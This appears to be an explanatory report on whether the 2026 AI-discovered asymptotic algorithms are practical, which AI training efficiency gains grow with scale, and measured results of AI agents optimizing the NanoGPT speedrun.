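Most of the autumn's new algorithms are probably faster only on inputs too large for any computer to hold. OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any input that could physically exist. For most of the other problems, the input size at which the new algorithm becomes faster is unknown, but the growth rates limit the possible speedup at realistic sizes. If the new algorithms' constant factors are no smaller than those of the old ones, the speedup is at most a factor of about 4 for minimum spanning trees, 4.5 for a Fourier transform of a million numbers, and 170 over Strassen's algorithm for matrices with 10,000 rows.

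### Strassen's crossover on real machines

People use Strassen's algorithm in practice. One round of it splits two n-by-n matrices into blocks of side h = n/2 and multiplies seven pairs of blocks instead of eight, but it adds or subtracts blocks 18 times instead of four. The ordinary method takes 16h³ − 4h² operations on individual numbers, and one round of Strassen's takes 14h³ + 11h². These are equal at h = 7.5, so one round of Strassen's takes fewer operations when n is greater than 15.

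Measured crossovers are much higher, because adding two blocks does one operation for every two numbers it fetches from memory, while a well-tuned multiplication reuses each number many times once it is in the cache. If each operation in the 18 block additions takes 50 times as long as one in a block multiplication, the crossover rises to about 900 rows.

In 2016 Jianyu Huang and colleagues reported gains on Intel processors for matrices with as few as about 500 rows. Two years later Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn compared Strassen's algorithm with Nvidia's own library on a V100 graphics processor:

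| Rounds of Strassen | Crossover, rows | Best measured speedup | Limit from the saved multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 1.19 | 1.31 |

Each further round needs larger matrices, so practical programs stop after one or two and save 10% to 16% of the time.

### Older galactic algorithms

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for an algorithm that outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The matrix multiplication records from Coppersmith and Winograd's in 1990 to those of 2025 are galactic because the methods behind them reach the low exponent only in a limit. These methods start with a small, efficient identity, combine N copies of it, and set some variables to zero so that the rest separates into independent matrix products. As N increases, the exponent approaches the record, but the matrices involved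 grow exponentially.

David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced an n log n method for multiplying integers in 2019. It uses Fourier transforms in 1,729 dimensions, and the published version switches to an older method for numbers with fewer than 2^(1729¹²) bits. Written out, that threshold would have about 2 × 10³⁸ digits.

### The satisfiability algorithms

OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm also has a size below which it simply tries every assignment, but OpenAI's paper does not state that size. Szeider calculated it the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's paper sets the algorithm's internal parameters according to the size of the formula, and the algorithm then tests whether it can do better than exhaustive search. Szeider worked through the parameters and tests in exact integer arithmetic to find the size at which exhaustive search stops,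 and published a short script that reproduces the result.

The algorithm in the main text is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the paper's best bound, is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. (131,071 is one less than 2¹⁷, which suggests that one of the tests rounds the logarithm of a logarithm.)

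The new method cannot overtake the best older algorithm below the input size at which it starts to differ from exhaustive search. Exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ steps, and older algorithms, which take about 1.307ⁿ, already beat it at much smaller sizes.

Better parameters alone would not be enough. The new bound is 2^(C·n·log log n/√log n), where C is a constant, and 1.307ⁿ is 2^(0.386n), so the new bound is lower only when C·log log n/√log n falls below 0.386. That happens at about 2⁵⁵⁷ (10¹⁶⁸) variables if C = 1, and at about 2^210,000 if C = 10. To be useful, the method needs C well below 1 or a better growth rate.

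Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. This figure is less certain than Szeider's because the summary Anthropic published with its paper gives no crossover size.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, uses the OpenAI result to criticize complexity theory. In 1965 Jack Edmonds proposed a definition of a "good" algorithm and gave exhaustive search as an example of a bad one. Later theorists settled on polynomial time as good and exponential time as bad. Recht argues that this definition no longer reflects real computation, since the new algorithm counts as a breakthrough but runs exhaustive search on every problem anyone could have. Recht's threshold of 10^(10²⁵) variables came from ChatGPT and is far higher than either of Szeider's. The criticism is about the algorithm's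 usefulness, and it holds with any of these thresholds. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a statement about growth rates, and it is false wherever the crossover lies.

According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result also gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

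### Limits on the possible savings

If the new algorithm's constant factor is at least as large as the old one's, the speedup at a given input size is at most the old growth rate divided by the new one. The table ignores o(1) terms.

| Problem | Input | Older method | Calculation | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | Any physical network | Chazelle, 2000 | α ≤ 4 | 4 |
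| Fourier transform | 2²⁰ numbers | Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | 20/√20 | 4.5 |
| Matrix multiplication | 10,000 rows | Strassen, 1969 | 10,000^(2.807 − 2.25) | 170 |
| Subset Sum | 120 numbers | 1974 method | 2^(0.01 × 120) | 2.3 |
| Matching | 1 million points | 1980 method | √1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Integer multiplication, October version | 2⁵⁰ bits | Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | 50^(2⁻¹⁸²) | 1 + 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

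Each limit is also the largest factor by which the new algorithm's constant can exceed the old one's before the new algorithm becomes slower. A matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent of 9/4 can have a constant up to 170 times Strassen's and still match its speed at 10,000 rows. At a million rows, where one matrix fills 8 terabytes, the constant can be up to 2,200 times Strassen's.

For minimum spanning trees, α is very small because it is the inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. In *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, Cristian considers the problem solved in practice. Prim's older method is already linear on networks with many links per point, so a new algorithm would gain even less there.

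In practice, programmers often use Kruskal's method instead of Chazelle's algorithm. It sorts the links by weight and takes about m·log₂ m steps for m links, or 30 steps per link for a billion links. A linear-time algorithm could save more than a factor of 4 over Kruskal's method. But the randomized linear-time algorithm of 1995 offered the same saving and has not replaced the simple methods, which suggests that constant factors matter more here than asymptotic running time.

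The matrix multiplication limit is unusual because a theorem supports it. For n = 10,000, the lower bound Maier describes is 500 million multiplications or divisions. Strassen's algorithm, applied recursively down to single numbers, uses about 170 billion, so no algorithm can reduce that count by more than a factor of about 340. Maier does not expect the result to change practical computing.

The Fourier transform limit rises slowly, from 3.2 for a thousand numbers to 5.5 for a billion. OpenAI's first improvement was so slight that Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that it beat the old method only "in some VERY theoretical sense".

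Specialists can value a result very differently from people who want faster programs. The October method for integer multiplication saves a factor of (log n)^ε, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless calls it an enormous improvement. The 2007 record improved on the previous one by less than a factor of log log n, and (log n)^ε eventually grows exponentially faster than log log n. At 2⁵⁰ bits, however, log₂ log₂ n is 5.6, while (log n)^ε first differs from 1 in the 55th decimal place. Halving the running time would require log n to reach 2^(2¹⁸²).

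### Where the large constants come from

*What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), an essay by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains the integer method step by step. Multiplying large integers takes a few Fourier transforms. The new method uses a transform whose length is a product of k different primes, so the values can be arranged in a k-dimensional grid and transformed along each axis.

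Programs normally handle one axis at a time. The new method handles all the axes together and groups matching steps into Walsh transforms. A Walsh transform takes 2ᵏ numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and mixes neighboring pairs along each axis in turn. OpenAI's model found a way to share work between many Walsh transforms, but this saves only a little, and only when k is large and the batch of transforms is enormous.

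The grid can use each prime only once, so its size grows very quickly with the number of axes. Ten axes need at least 6.5 billion values, and 20 axes need at least 5.6 × 10²⁶, far more than all the world's computers could store.

An algorithm can be galactic because of its minimum grid size or, separately, because of its constant factor. Buterin judges most, but not all, of the recent AI algorithms galactic. The most worrying possible exception is a rumored attack on elliptic-curve encryption, which would be very expensive but might be feasible against some systems in use.

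### Rounding errors and memory traffic

Operation counts also leave out rounding errors. Nicholas Higham showed in 1990 that each round of Strassen's algorithm can make the worst-case error bound about 12 times larger, compared with four times for the ordinary method when the matrix doubles in size. Two rounds can therefore reduce accuracy by about one decimal digit, which many applications can tolerate.

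Pass's explicit 9/4 algorithm has a more serious problem if a programmer replaces its symbol ε with a small number. In 16-digit arithmetic, dividing by ε = 10⁻⁸ magnifies rounding errors from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸, and the unwanted terms elsewhere are also about 10⁻⁸. One use of the trick therefore loses half the digits, and the algorithm combines many uses. Treating ε as a symbol avoids this but requires extra arithmetic. The problem is solvable in principle, since James Demmel and colleagues proved in 2007 that numerically stable algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best exponent, whatever it is.

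Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the new bounds for the Fourier transform count each weighted sum of two values as one step, whatever the weights. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the standard transform needs at least (n/2)·log₂ n such steps if no weight is larger than 1. Any asymptotically faster method must therefore use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors. Exact arithmetic modulo a whole number, as in integer multiplication, has no rounding errors.

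Memory traffic may matter even more. A fast Fourier transform of a billion complex numbers takes about 150 operations per number and has to move at least 32 bytes per number, 16 in and 16 out, which is about five operations per byte. Nvidia's A100 chip can do about six double-precision operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so moving the data already takes longer than the arithmetic. Cutting the arithmetic by a factor of 5.5 would save almost nothing unless the new method also moved less data.

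### From theory to practice

Some impractical theoretical results did lead to useful methods, after anything from a few years to several decades:

| Result | First published | Practical version | Years between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 1969 | David Bailey's program for the Cray-2 supercomputer, 1988 | 19 | Larger matrices, careful programming |
| Linear programming in polynomial time | 1979 | Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method, 1984 | 5 | A different algorithm |
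| Low-density parity-check codes, which correct transmission errors | 1962 | Rediscovery by David MacKay and Radford Neal, 1996 | 34 | Faster hardware |
| Computing on encrypted data without decrypting it | 2009 | Central step in under 0.1 seconds, 2016 | 7 | Simpler schemes |
| Sorting networks of the best possible depth | 1983 | None | 43 so far | Simpler versions, still too large |
| Coppersmith–Winograd matrix multiplication | 1990 | None | 36 so far | Lower exponents, still galactic |

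The successes started much closer to practical use than the satisfiability algorithms did. In 2011 the central step of computing on encrypted data took up to half an hour, so reaching 0.1 seconds required a speedup of about 18,000 times. Strassen's algorithm had a small constant factor from the start, and the first polynomial-time method for linear programming was replaced by a different one.

Simplification began almost immediately in 2026. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Kintali had each posted a proof of the satisfiability result, and Computational Complexity notes that both aimed for simplicity over the best bounds. Majdoddin then used Claude models to lower the crossover of Anthropic's algorithm. Because language models can do much of this work, the historical delays may overstate how long it will take. So far, though, the evidence about the autumn's algorithms is mainly proofs and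 step counts, not timings of working programs.

Matching and matrix multiplication have the most room for a practical gain. But the factor of 1,000 for matching is optimistic, because an "almost linear" bound can include a sizable extra factor and existing programs usually run much faster than their worst-case bounds. People are also competing to lower the growth rates further. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks the records, ranks algorithms by big-O bounds, so a version with a much smaller constant would not count as progress there.

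## Which efficiency gains in AI training grow with scale?

Few known improvements to AI training save a larger share of the computation as training runs get bigger. The largest by far was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most other improvements, including FlashAttention and the Muon optimizer, appear to save about the same share at every scale. People found all the clear published examples of savings that grow with scale, while automated searches have mostly found constant-factor speedups.

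### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token of a text well. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers spend more computation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Researchers find E, A and a by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve.

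Researchers compare two training recipes by calculating how much computation each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new recipe needs half as much computation as the old one.

Suppose both recipes have the same E and A, but the old one has exponent a₁ and the new one has a larger exponent, a₂. With C operations, the new recipe gets within A·C^(−a₂) of the minimum loss. The old recipe needs C^(a₂/a₁) operations to get equally close, so

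gain = C^(a₂/a₁) / C = C^(a₂/a₁ − 1).

For exponents of 0.05 and 0.055, the gain is C^0.1, which grows about fourfold when C grows a millionfold. This corresponds to an asymptotic speedup. If the recipes share an exponent and differ only in A, the gain is the same at every scale, like a constant-factor speedup.

The parallel with algorithms is inexact. Two models with the same loss do not give the same answers. A scaling law is only a curve fitted to measurements, so nobody can prove that a gain will keep growing beyond the largest run tried.

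### From LSTMs to transformers

Early estimates of progress did not consider scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given performance had fallen. They found that it had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

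Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements that add up to this total. They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
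|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterward | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sine-wave encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Below 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Undoing four of the changes at once should have increased the compute needed for training 3.55-fold if their effects multiplied, but it increased it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing changes this way to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T and so make engine improvements look more important than they were.

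They then trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with the four changes undone, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The two transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, but the LSTM's was 0.067. By the formula above, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation.

This gain has a crossover size too. The fitted curves for the modern transformer and the LSTM meet at roughly 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM would be more efficient. (That is an extrapolation, since the fits start at 10¹⁶.) The gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extended to the typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the results give:

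| Source | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, is a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute (C) for a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. The Chinchilla researchers found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

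Kaplan's advice does little harm at moderate scale, but it leaves very large models increasingly short of data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching away from it, which gives a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 for 10²² and 18 for 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and many may not have.

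### Progress that depends on the baseline

If a gain grows with scale, measured progress can continue without any new ideas. When a developer trains a larger transformer every year using the same recipe, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to become 63% more efficient per year relative to LSTMs, but would show no improvement relative to ordinary transformers.

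Progress also looks much slower if the size of the run stays fixed. At 10¹⁶ operations, the improvements since 2012 may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a decade. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis based on an earlier version of the study, reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept enlarging their runs, but would have doubled only about every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the gain at that fixed size still comes from the single switch to transformers.

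The size of the transformer's advantage is very uncertain. The total gain would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude and leaves out improvements in training data.

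Data may account for much of the rest. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this before anyone had tested it directly. Patel and Han then tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by training models with every combination of seven public recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

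This does not contradict the LSTM result, since all seven recipes were transformers. Patel and Han also warn that their runs may have been too small to reveal gains that grow with scale. Better data may help large runs less than small ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones.

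*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about model design. It estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

### New exponents in 2026

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that changes in design can affect the exponent as well as the constant. Many researchers had assumed that they affect only the constant, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent between old and new transformers.

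A transformer consists of a stack of similar blocks. Model growth, the most successful method tested, starts training with a fairly shallow stack. Partway through, the program copies the middle blocks to make the stack deeper, then trains the copies separately. This may work because a network learns simple patterns first and cannot make much use of the extra depth early on.

| Operations in the standard transformer's run | Gain from model growth |
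|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.55 |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ (different dataset) | 1.8 |
| 10²⁵ (projection) | 2.7 |

The third figure comes from comparing fitted curves, but the researchers also trained a model at about that scale, eight times the largest run used for the fits. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. Between the first two rows, the gain rises by about 9% for each tenfold increase in computation, whereas the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers rises by a factor of 2.4 for the same increase.

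A smaller change, which rescales the values passing between groups of blocks and adds back the output of an earlier group, also raised the exponent. Its gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range as the first two rows. Simply making the transformer deeper gave a constant gain of 1.08.

These results depended on tuning each design separately. When Chen and colleagues gave the modified transformer the settings that worked best for the standard one, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. Earlier studies that found equal exponents may have missed some differences for this reason.

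### Well-known advances

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, divides advances into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. The split comes from Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, who based it partly on published results and partly on experiments with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

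| Change | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The experiments support the split only weakly. The "independent" gains shrank on the larger model, and the "dependent" changes made both models less efficient, though the larger one less so. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. The literature review agrees with Gundlach and colleagues about the transformer, though it estimates the gain at a factor of 20 to 50 in the 2017 runs, compared with their extrapolated 77.

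Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022. It computes attention in blocks small enough for a graphics processor's fast on-chip memory and combines them using running totals, so it never stores the full table of comparisons between tokens. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 1 because it reduces memory traffic, not the number of operations.

In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model (1.3 times faster) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.5 times faster). The speedup can vary with model size and text length, but it has an upper limit because a processor cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

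Sparse attention, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2019, compares each of a text's n tokens with only about √n others, for a total of about n√n comparisons instead of n². At a million tokens, that is about a thousand times fewer comparisons. The speedup is asymptotic because it grows with the length of the text, but sparse attention also changes what the model computes, so the model may learn less from each token.

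The compute-equivalent gain from sparse attention does not necessarily grow with the size of the training run. If a developer trains a much larger model on texts of the same length, the saving on attention stays bounded. Sparse attention matters most when developers use the extra computation to handle longer texts.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have far more parameters without a matching increase in operations. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought points to two later scaling studies in which the gain grew with computation, so it probably does depend on scale. Its size is uncertain, because one study estimated a gain of 7 for 10²² operations and the other a gain of 20 for 10²⁰, and it is hard to reconcile a higher figure with a smaller run.

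Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the changes to a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out their strength in different directions. METR (2026) notes that Muon came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), developers used it to train Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

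Studies disagree about how Muon's gain changes with scale:

- It shrinks in Ma and colleagues' *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), where the speedup of the best optimizers of this type over AdamW fell from 1.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion.
- It holds steady in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), provided that the settings change correctly with model size. Chen and colleagues put this steady gain at about 40%.
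- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also found a constant gain. AdamW and Muon had almost the same exponent, about 0.05, and Muon needed 1.55 times less computation to reach a given loss.
- It could grow in theory. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, used a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. A stand-in for Muon had an exponent of 0.31 as the model got larger, compared with 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW. They leave open whether this carries over to real language models.

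The measurements on real models therefore suggest a gain that is constant or shrinks with scale. The gain may also be smaller when measured in training time than in operations. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models when both had the same training time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the time in those tests. Another optimizer, ADANA, may do better at large scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), its gain over AdamW increased with computation and reached about 40%.

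### Who found the gains that grow

People designed the transformer, Chinchilla scaling, mixture of experts and model growth. Automated searches for better designs are older than the transformer, but their best-known results either seem to be constant-factor gains or lose their advantage in larger models.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced a form of neural architecture search in which one network generates designs for another. The system trains a network from each design, measures its accuracy and uses the result to improve later designs. Their search for an image-recognition network trained 12,800 candidates. A separate search found a replacement for the LSTM's basic unit that predicted text better, but transformers soon made it irrelevant.

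In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google published Primer, a transformer variant found by evolutionary search. The search made random changes to the program that defines a transformer, trained the results briefly and kept the best. Most of the improvement came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the activation function, and mixing each token's values with those of its neighbors inside the attention step. In one test with 500 million parameters, Primer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of four.

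Primer's designers reported that its savings increase with scale, but only the absolute number of operations saved grows, because the runs get larger. On their logarithmic plots, the fitted lines for Primer and the standard transformer are parallel, so the ratio of the compute they need is constant.

Google researchers used a similar evolutionary search to find the Lion optimizer in 2023. Lion changes every parameter by the same amount and uses recent training only to decide whether to raise or lower it. It needs less memory than AdamW, and its designers reported up to a fivefold saving in computation for image models. It has done less well on language models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion could beat AdamW with large enough batches of data, but lost this advantage in larger models and scaled poorly at 720 million parameters.

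Researchers have since turned to language models to propose designs. In July 2025 a system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 new attention designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It screened them on very small models and compared accuracy at fixed sizes, so the results cannot show whether the gains grow with scale. AI companies publish little about their newest training recipes, so their own AI systems may have found unpublished gains that do.

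Automated searches are poorly suited to detecting such gains because they test many candidates, which means each test must be small. A budget of 10²⁰ operations allows 100 tests of 10¹⁸ operations each, or 100,000 tests of 10¹⁵. If the gain from model growth shrinks by the same 9% for each tenfold reduction below 10¹⁸, it disappears at about 10¹⁵, so the search with 100,000 tests would find no benefit. A search could instead test every candidate at several sizes and score how fast the gain rises, but it would have to tune each candidate separately, as Chen and colleagues did, and could test far fewer of them.

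## How much have AI agents sped up AI training code?

AI agents working on their own have made training code only 1% to 2% more efficient when people had already tuned it heavily. They have saved 10% to 20% from weaker starting points. These figures come from public tests in 2026 that involved training small models, and agents running on newer AI models did much better than those running on older ones. Most of the gains are either constant-factor or untested on larger models, and none is known to grow with the size of the training run.

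### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they may change the model's design, the optimizer, the kernels and almost anything else. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

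In April 2026 METR sorted the records, with help from an AI model, by how original each idea was:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighboring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
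| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so all the deep ideas and breakthroughs together contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One of the simpler records came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool, which gave a 30% gain.

METR also labeled where the ideas came from. "Imported" ideas, taken directly from a paper or library, gave a speedup of 6.7x, "adapted" ones gave 3.0x, and ideas "invented" for the speedrun gave 1.6x. The first 20 records mostly brought the code up to date with published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. About a third of the later records were inventions.

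Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person:

- Hiverge improved the way the chips share work, and the connections that skip layers.
- Locus merged steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster improved a kernel's use of memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and had training begin with shorter texts. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

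METR rated none of the four agent records as deep. But four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. The record list also leaves out failed attempts and does not show how much guidance or computing power the agents had.

Contamination is another problem, since a model may have seen the winning ideas during training. METR later found that Claude Opus 4.7, given a version of the code from November 2024, said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added one from a record set after that date. Even with detailed hints, though, the best models of 2025 struggled to reimplement earlier records, as Zhao found that year in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*.

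### Agents and people on the same budget

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare agents with people, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Let A(s) be the percentage improvement an agent achieves after spending s dollars, and H(s) the improvement people achieve for the same money. The horizon is the budget at which

A(s) = H(s).

The agent makes more progress per dollar than people on budgets below the horizon, and less on budgets above it. The horizon is based on total progress, so a sensible manager would switch from agents to people somewhat earlier, once the next dollar spent on the agent buys less progress than a dollar spent on people. The method assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people.

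To estimate H(s), METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR then used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the other records from their code. Corrected to match the interviews, these estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate excludes the published research that contributors drew on.

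METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their final versions were no faster when METR timed them again, although both agents had seemed to make progress. Training times and losses vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that was just lucky.

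Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The gains are small, and they do not depend on that assumption. The speedrun's contributors had cut the training time by 57% since January 2025. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on the speedrun. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, so a better setup could cut costs, but METR doubted it would raise the final speedup much.

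Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from a shorter training schedule of 1,390 steps instead of 1,450, with a larger share of them in the last stage, which uses longer texts. GPT-5.5 identified slow data loading from its timing logs and reorganized it, which the speedrun's maintainer called the "coolest" change of the batch. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were too specific to the contest. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which is no use when training a model without a target loss.

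### The optimizer track

Agents have saved more in a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. They may change only the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters, and settings such as the learning rate. There is no time limit, so an optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps wins even if each step takes twice as long, which makes training slower overall.

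The AI company Prime Intellect has run two large experiments on this track. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. Opus needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

The agents had internet access and relied on it. They were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but the methods mostly came from proposals that people had posted for the same contest. When the researchers required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could beat the baseline. The researchers stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or steer it away from a dead end.

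For the second experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models in August, without internet access. By then people had lowered the record claim to 2,600 steps. The agents started from an ordinary tuned version of Muon that needs 3,290, and the score is the share of that gap they closed:

(3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600).

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, so it closed 564/690 of the gap, or 81.7%. That sounds close to the human record, and it is, but the whole gap is only a 21% reduction in steps. The table adds each model's saving over the baseline to selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

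| Model | Best result, steps | Share of gap closed | Fewer steps than baseline | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 17.1% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 11.2% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 10.9% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 7.5% | 6.1 |
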